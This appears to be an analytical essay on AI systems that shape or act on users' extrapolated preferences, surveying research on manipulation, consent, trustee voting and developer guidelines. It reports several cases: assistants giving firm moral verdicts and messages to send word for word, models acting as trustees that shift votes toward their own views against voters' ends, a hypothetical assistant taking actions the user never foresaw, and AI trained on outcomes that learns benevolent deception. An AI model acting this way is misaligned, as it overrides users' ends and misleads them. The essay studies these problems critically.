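An AI that always goes by the person's initial ratings will keep Bob a conspiracy theorist if he is already one when they meet, and will pull him back if he ever recovers. It can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. The AI would push him into the life of a poet and hold him there, even though he hated it once he had it.

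Carroll and colleagues compare these three rules with five others. An AI could follow the values a person would have developed without it, but it would then give up on helping her do better than that. It could be forbidden to alter that development at all, but in most of their examples it would then do nothing. It could look only one step ahead, but clickbait can be attractive even over one step. Designers could pick one set of values as the correct one, and Carroll and colleagues put CEV in this category. But somebody has to make that choice, and as Derek's case shows, an AI that pursues a set of values may drive the person away from them.

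Carroll and colleagues propose that an AI should act only if every version of the person that it could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. If several courses of action pass, it should choose one where no alternative would be better for some versions without being worse for others. This protects Bob, since his natural self would veto the conspiracies. But the more the versions disagree, the less the AI can do. They find that each of the eight notions either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that it is often impractical.

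The same numbers also fit a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has more energy, she approves of the nudges, including those she gets when she is tired. Under the cautious rule, she stays on the couch. Many people would want the trainer to encourage Diana, but hardly anyone would want the AI to convert Bob. Yet the two cases are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the numbers can distinguish them.

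One could object that tiredness isn't a value, and that a better model would record that Diana had wanted to exercise all along. Carroll and colleagues accept that their descriptions are incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. The objection does identify a difference that the ratings at each step don't capture. If Diana decided last Sunday to get fit, the trainer is helping her follow a standard she already holds, whereas Bob's AI is producing the standard by which he will later approve of it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing selves.

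### Limits on influence

If no single set of ratings will do, we could instead regulate how an AI changes a person's ratings. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, assume that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and propose five constraints on how they do it. A system should avoid setting a person's short-term wants against her deeper commitments. It shouldn't worsen factual errors that feed into her preferences. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. She should be able to look back and endorse the whole course of events. And there should be a limit on how much the system changes what she wants.

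For that last constraint, they compare her expected preferences with the ones she would have had under some baseline, such as no AI at all or, in education, a human tutor. Both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time have to stay below a limit:

gap at each step ≤ maximum gap

sum of the gaps over all steps ≤ total budget

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant raises the weight Nora gives her father by 0.05 a week, when it would otherwise have stayed the same. She would hardly notice any one week's change. But after ten weeks, the gap between the weight and what it would have been is 0.5, and the weekly gaps add up to 2.75. A limit of 0.3 on the gap would have stopped the assistant in the seventh week.

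The constraint on endorsement has the same weakness as later consent, since Kanwal and Tran judge it from the person's final preferences, which the system may have shaped. The other constraints reduce this danger, because an assistant that may not mislead Nora or change her preferences very much has much less room to manufacture her approval. But a limit on influence also blocks good changes. It would restrict a teacher as much as a propagandist unless somebody had chosen a baseline that allowed for teaching. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases like addiction, where a person's existing preferences may be part of the harm. They say that their constraints reflect normative choices, and that more such choices are needed to decide which changes count as improvements.

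### Influence in real conversations

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their colleagues used AI models to rate about 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, for this kind of influence. A conversation had *disempowerment potential* if it risked giving the user a distorted view of reality, leading her to value judgments that weren't authentically hers, or getting her to act against her own values. The researchers separately looked for *actualised* disempowerment, meaning signs in the conversation that one of these things had happened.

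The researchers found severe disempowerment potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates that include less serious cases varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, the highest rate of any subject. Software development made up around 40% of all use but carried minimal risk. Actualised disempowerment followed a similar pattern at lower rates. Potential and actualised disempowerment were both more common in conversations with "amplifying factors", such as a user's emotional attachment to the assistant, though this is only a correlation.

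In some of the conversations, the assistant passed firm moral judgment on a partner or relative it knew only from the user's account, or wrote personal messages that users seem to have sent word for word. Nora could easily ask whether she owes her father a visit and get a confident answer, along with a text message to send him.

The study is good evidence that assistants are in a position to shape people's values and sometimes appear to do so, but weaker evidence of how often anyone's values change. The researchers saw only the conversations, so they couldn't tell what a user would have come to think if she had talked to her sister instead, or whether she held the same view a month later. Still, even a low rate would affect many people when millions use an assistant every day.

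Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to others. Their approval fell below the usual level when they showed signs of having acted on the assistant's value judgments or scripts, and some said they regretted it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. A company that took such ratings as proof that its assistant was serving people's own ends would be relying on a form of later consent, and the ratings would be least reliable from users the assistant had misled.

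## Limits on acting for a person's extrapolated preferences

If what Nora's friend does this morning would itself cause her to thank him later, her thanks can't justify it, and he needs some other permission. He could ask for her consent beforehand, show that she would have given it, or let her refuse at any point. He could also help her think the question through instead of predicting what she would conclude. AI developers already rely on versions of these conditions, and each suits some changes in values better than others.

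### Consent given beforehand

Some people with bipolar disorder sign a directive while they are well, asking their doctors to treat them during a manic episode even if they refuse. A woman who signs one after four episodes knows what mania does to her, what the treatment is like and how she felt about it afterwards. Doctors who follow her directive are overruling her refusal on instructions she gave while she was well.

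Consent like this works well when a person wants help to meet a standard she already holds. If Nora asks her friend to talk her out of more Saturday shifts, because she always agrees to them in a weak moment, he can appeal to her own rule. Such consent also suits aspirations. For example, a music student can ask her teacher to keep her at the symphonies when she begs to stop. It can even cover some transformative experiences, such as joining an army, where people agree to something that may change them without knowing how they will feel about the change.

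But people can also consent to an extrapolation without any idea of what it will involve. Suppose Nora switches on a setting that lets an AI assistant act on her "considered wishes", expecting it to cancel a few forgotten subscriptions. It starts declining shifts for her and booking buses to her father's house. She consented without knowing what the assistant would do, whereas the woman with the directive had named an illness, a treatment and a reason. The more Nora's idealised self, in Yudkowsky's sense, differs from her, the less she can know about what she is agreeing to.

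When Nora protests, someone also has to decide whether her protest withdraws her consent. A patient in a manic episode can't reason well, which is a reason to side with their earlier self. But Nora is as lucid in the spring as she was when she chose the setting, so her protest should count as withdrawing her consent.

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI systems should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, also gives consent a central place. It uses "consented guidance" for cases where users authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher-order goals, and "technocratic imposition" for cases where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Nora's setting mixes the two, because she authorised the guidance but the assistant filled in the goals.

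### Enoch's two values of autonomy

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who wrote on paternalism) objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Nobody owes rent on a flat just because she would have agreed to take it. In 2017 the philosopher David Enoch argued that hypothetical consent can still matter, because people who care about autonomy care about two different things. *Sovereignty* is having the say over one's own affairs, and *non-alienation* is living by one's deepest commitments. Someone who freely chooses a life at odds with everything she cares about has only sovereignty, while someone steered by others into a life that fits her commitments has only non-alienation.

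Hypothetical consent doesn't let a person decide for herself, because she hasn't actually made the choice, but it can show that an action fits her commitments. If a surgeon finds an unexpected growth during an operation, the patient is unconscious and can't decide, so the surgeon does well to consider what she would have agreed to. By the same reasoning, a doctor should not give blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who is firmly committed to his religion's ban on transfusions.

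This helps explain some earlier cases. Fred's wish to be free of hatred is plausibly one of his deepest commitments, so someone who stops the murder for Fred's sake takes away his say but keeps him from acting against that commitment. Agnes is most deeply committed to her faith, so her brother both takes away her say and acts against her deepest commitment. The consent she would give after years of reading would show only the later Agnes's commitments.

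Hypothetical consent best supports correcting a person's choices by a standard they already hold. It gives weaker support for acting on their aspirations, because the commitment is still forming. It gives almost none for causing them to have a transformative experience, because they may gain the commitments that would lead them to approve of it only through the experience.

Acting for a person's extrapolated preferences also fails whenever it matters that the person makes the decision herself. Suppose an AI understood Nora's political convictions better than she did, and cast her vote exactly as they required. Nora would still have lost her vote, even if she had no grounds to object to how the AI cast it.

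Enoch's distinction may also explain why hardly anybody minds when someone hands Fred box B. Most people don't care about deciding for themselves which box to open or which bus to take, as long as they get what they want, but they usually care a great deal about deciding how to spend their weekends or whether to keep their faith.

### A standing right to refuse

Yudkowsky's rule for friends, under which Fred's continued disagreement settles the matter, leaves the final decision to the person as she is now. Nora can still go to work even if her friend is wrong about her deepest commitments or about what a month of thinking would do. A right to refuse covers any change she can foresee, including a transformative one such as becoming a vampire, because she can refuse before it happens.

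The right to refuse protects Nora much less against gradual changes that the intervention itself causes, because she has hardly anything to refuse at the start and may not want to refuse by the end. To help here, the right has to cover the influence as well as its result, so somebody has to tell her about the influence while she still has her old values.

Another limit is that people may not notice the decisions they would refuse. Suppose an assistant makes 20 small decisions for Nora every day, and she would object to one of them if she knew. If she checks a tenth of the decisions at random, she will catch about one objectionable decision every ten days and miss the other nine. She could have refused those nine too, just as an employee can opt out of a pension plan even if he has never read the form.

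Some refusals also seem to deserve less respect than others. A man in a manic episode who never signed a directive can refuse treatment as firmly as Nora refuses the bus. Feinberg's test gives a reason to treat the two differently, because the man may be unable to choose voluntarily. But a lucid refusal still counts, even if someone expects the person to outgrow the values behind it. Respecting lucid refusals means that people like Diana, who would be glad of the push once they had more energy, sometimes stay on the couch.

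### Helping the person reflect

Nora's friend could ask her when she last saw her father, go through her diary with her, and then let her decide what to do. If she chose to change her weekends, she would have reached the new priority herself. This approach works best for corrections and aspirations. Reflection is less helpful for a transformative experience, though she can sometimes try a new life for a month before committing herself, which she can't do with parenthood. The approach is useless for the unconscious patient, and of little use to Nora if her father will die before she has had enough time to think.

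The helper also influences the result by choosing the questions. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that nobody can ask a person to compare everything with everything else. To learn whether she values integrity, for instance, someone has to ask about particular trade-offs, such as telling the truth against being kind, and he needs an idea of what integrity is to choose them. They want AI systems to represent people's values in enough detail to distinguish changes a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by outside pressure. In one of their examples, an assistant asks what a user means by health and finds that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. A question like that would help to distinguish Ruth from Tom without anyone hiding their cigarettes.

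*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested guided reflection in two small studies. In one, 21 people watched a blue agent pick apples and collect garbage on a simulated farm. The blue agent and three others each owned a quarter of the land, and participants judged whether the blue one was behaving respectfully. After they commented on a few examples, a language model guessed which features they were going by, suggested others, and asked whether these mattered. It then used the whole conversation to predict how each person would judge new examples.

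The predictions were 68% accurate on a measure that gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful behaviour. A similar system that collected comments without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In the other study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when any choice would harm someone, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. This second result is much less certain because so few people took part.

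In the farm study, people's ends differed so much that a single model of "respect" would have represented almost nobody. Blair and colleagues counted 12 features that participants used to define respect. One person cared only whether the blue agent stayed on its own land, others combined seven features, and only one pair of participants used the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's answers scored 48%, no better than guessing, while networks each trained on one person's answers averaged 59%.

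The system may have helped shape these ends as well as find them. Several participants revised their definitions after it suggested a feature they hadn't thought of, and seven of the 21 changed their minds enough to go through the examples again. Participants also judged the test examples after the dialogue, so the system may have scored well partly because it had helped create the definitions it was predicting. To separate finding from shaping, researchers could also collect judgments before the dialogue, or suggest different features to different people and see whether their definitions diverged.

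Blair and colleagues regard the revisions as a benefit because they think people in unfamiliar situations construct their preferences rather than recall existing ones. That view is reasonable for apples and garbage, but if an assistant suggested to Nora that a good daughter visits every week, the source of the suggestion would matter much more.

### Voting in a person's long-term interest

An AI that can't ask a person to reflect may have to judge for itself what would be good for her. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when language models do this, using two roles from political theory. A *delegate* votes as the people she represents would vote, and a *trustee* votes for what she judges to be in their interest.

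The researchers used GPT-4o to write profiles of 100 imaginary American voters, and then ran four models from OpenAI and Anthropic in both roles. As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote on a policy. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for that person, in the short term and in the long term. The researchers combined the scores with a weight, α, that they could vary:

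value of a vote = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

They also tried a version with scores for six five-year periods. Finally, they asked each model for its own view of every policy, without reference to any voter.

On contested questions such as immigration and the minimum wage, the trustees moved towards the models' own views when the long term counted heavily. Claude Sonnet's predicted votes matched its own view 57% of the time, but its trustee votes matched it 72% of the time. For GPT-4o the figure rose from 63% to 83%. The effect depended strongly on the voter's politics:

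| Voter profiles | Predicted votes that matched the model's own view | Long-term trustee votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| **Republicans** | 19% | 62% |
| **Independents** | 78% | 81% |
| **Democrats** | 92% | 86% |

One of the profiles is Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare at 55 for her in the short term and 70 in the long term, against 75 and 50 for going without it. The two options tie when α, the weight on the short term, is one half. Maria votes no if the designers set α higher and yes if they set it lower. How much weight Maria gives the future is one of her ends, and here the designers chose it for her.

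Margaret, also a Republican, is in poor health. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a government pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As her trustee, it gave the pension scores of 85 and 90 for her, against 50 and 40 without it. Both scores favor the pension, so the trustee votes yes whatever α is, and giving weight to the long term does not explain the switch. The calculation leaves out her belief in self-reliance. Unless she holds that belief only because she thinks it will leave her better off, voting for the pension on her behalf is ends paternalism.

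Trustees did better by one measure on five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and the safety of genetically modified food. Votes for Republican profiles matched the expert position 87% of the time, up from 68%. Part of that increase could come from correcting voters' mistaken beliefs about means. A voter may oppose fluoride in the water because she wrongly believes that it does nothing for teeth, but another may know that it works and still object to the government adding it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two voters.

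As Fulay and colleagues acknowledge, imaginary voters can't confirm the predictions or say whether they would want a trustee. Better models have since been released, but on contested questions each company's larger model shifted more than its smaller one, so greater capability may not solve the problem. The trustees also judged what would *benefit* a voter, not what she would want with more information. Questions about benefit are easier to answer with one's own values. A designer who wants extrapolated preferences could easily end up with judgments of benefit instead.

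### What developers tell their assistants

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al. 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its assistant Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. One of the values it lists is "people's autonomy and right to self-determination". Under it, if a user wants help with something legal that endangers only herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally side with her autonomy. This provision concerns ends, and it protects people like Tom, who know the risk and think the pleasure is worth it.

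Their provision on dependence comes closer to extrapolation, because it allows the kinds of reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. If she has told Claude that she wants to become a better programmer, explaining the code serves her stated end, so the provision concerns means. If she has said nothing, Claude has to guess what she would endorse, and it could attribute to her an end she doesn't have. The stakes are usually low, because the guess affects how Claude helps her and she can reply that she just wants the code. They are higher when someone relies on Claude for company or for advice about her family.

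Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. This provision could concern either means, if flourishing is whatever the user thinks it is, or ends, if Claude applies its own standard.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, directs the company's models to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, and then to respect her decision. This instruction concerns means, since it appeals to goals the user already has, and it leaves her free to refuse the advice. The Model Spec also protects users' ends by forbidding the assistant to steer them in pursuit of its own agenda. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, a December 2025 update added instructions to love humanity and to be curious and warm. These concern the assistant's character and don't specify what a loving assistant should do when a user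 wants something that seems bad for her.

The two companies say they mostly want their assistants to advise people and then let them decide, but Anthropic's study of disempowerment found conversations in which its assistant did not do this.

### Sunstein's choice engines

In a 2024 article, Sunstein discussed what he calls *choice engines*, AI tools that help people choose products. They could give consumers information they lack and correct for biases such as neglect of the future. Unlike a fuel-economy rule, they could also recommend an efficient car to someone who drives all week and a cheaper one to someone who drives only on Sundays.

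So far, such an engine works like a GPS with better maps, helping people reach ends they already have. But Sunstein also considers engines that take account of the harm people do to their future selves. If such an engine ranks a fast car lower because the buyer will probably wish she had saved the money, it needs a weight for her later wish against her present one. This weight plays the same role as Maria's α. The engine would still be working with her ends if it let her set the weight herself. If it sets the weight without telling her, it replaces her ends, even though she can still buy any car she likes.

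Sunstein warns that companies could also use these tools to exploit people's ignorance and biases. Laukkonen and colleagues draw on his 2026 work for the view that AI in liberal societies should preserve freedom of choice and help fill gaps in people's information, without settling on one idea of the good life. They also take from it a warning against "silent paternalism". The silence matters because an engine that has enough information about a buyer to find the right car for her may also be able to make her want a different one.

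### Objective about means only?

*Position*, the 2026 paper that objects to CEV because it could lead an AI to deceive people, offers an alternative that doesn't require extrapolating humanity's wishes. Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan, who wrote it, propose that an AI should be as competent as it can within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this "an objectivity of means, not of ends". They argue that these qualities help with almost any goal, much as Rawls's primary goods do. The user's goal determines what counts as success, so if she wants a profitable business, a business plan succeeds if the business makes money.

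Kazeev and Phan also see a danger in judging an AI by results. Someone who overestimates her chances may train harder for a marathon, and someone who isn't told the good news about a doomed business plan may drop it sooner. An AI trained only to produce good outcomes would therefore learn to deceive people for their own benefit. They regard this as the counterpart of flattery, and they rule out both by making honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh. Under their rule, an AI in the position of Nora's friend couldn't lie to her about her shift, whatever she might think of the lie a month later.

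That is a real advantage over CEV, but the claim to be objective about means alone goes too far. Suppose a man wants an AI to tell him that his late wife had forgiven him, although he knows that it has no idea. He wants the comfort more than the truth. A refusal may well be right, but it doesn't serve the ranking he has. Kazeev and Phan reply to this kind of objection by distinguishing the values people aspire to from the preferences they reveal, and they say that people aspire to honest AI. Most people probably do. For someone who doesn't, the limit imposes an end, and for someone who only half does, it relies on a modest extrapolation of the kind they hoped to avoid. (The limit on lawbreaking is different, since it mainly protects other people and so isn't paternalism.)

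### Who says what flourishing is

Laukkonen and colleagues ask when an AI might resist or redirect a user's stated wishes for the sake of her longer-term flourishing, and what should happen if the AI and the user disagree about what that flourishing is. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing: individuals, communities, companies, democratic institutions or some combination. They think these questions have no purely technical answers, and leave them open.

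Some of their technical suggestions already lean towards an answer. They would train models to resist short-term preferences that conflict with long-term goals the user has *stated*. If the user ranks those goals first, this corrects her choice of means. But they also suggest that an assistant's memory could give long-term projects and reflective values priority over impulsive requests. A person may have a long-term project and still prefer to do something else this Saturday. Whether the project should come first depends on how much weight she gives each, and an assistant following the priority rule would decide that for her.

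One sign of success they mention is a user's shift from impulsive to reflective desires. Developers who trained an assistant on that measure would reward it for making people more reflective, whether or not those people wanted to be. The assistant would then shape how its users later judged it, as Bob's AI did.

They propose to handle disagreement about the good life by letting many communities adapt AI systems to their own values. This would stop one company from setting the ends of everyone who uses its model, but it would do less for a person who disagrees with her own community. Agnes's church could offer her an assistant that strengthened her faith, and her brother could find her one that encouraged her doubts. She would still need to choose the assistant herself, know what it was designed to encourage, and be free to stop using it.
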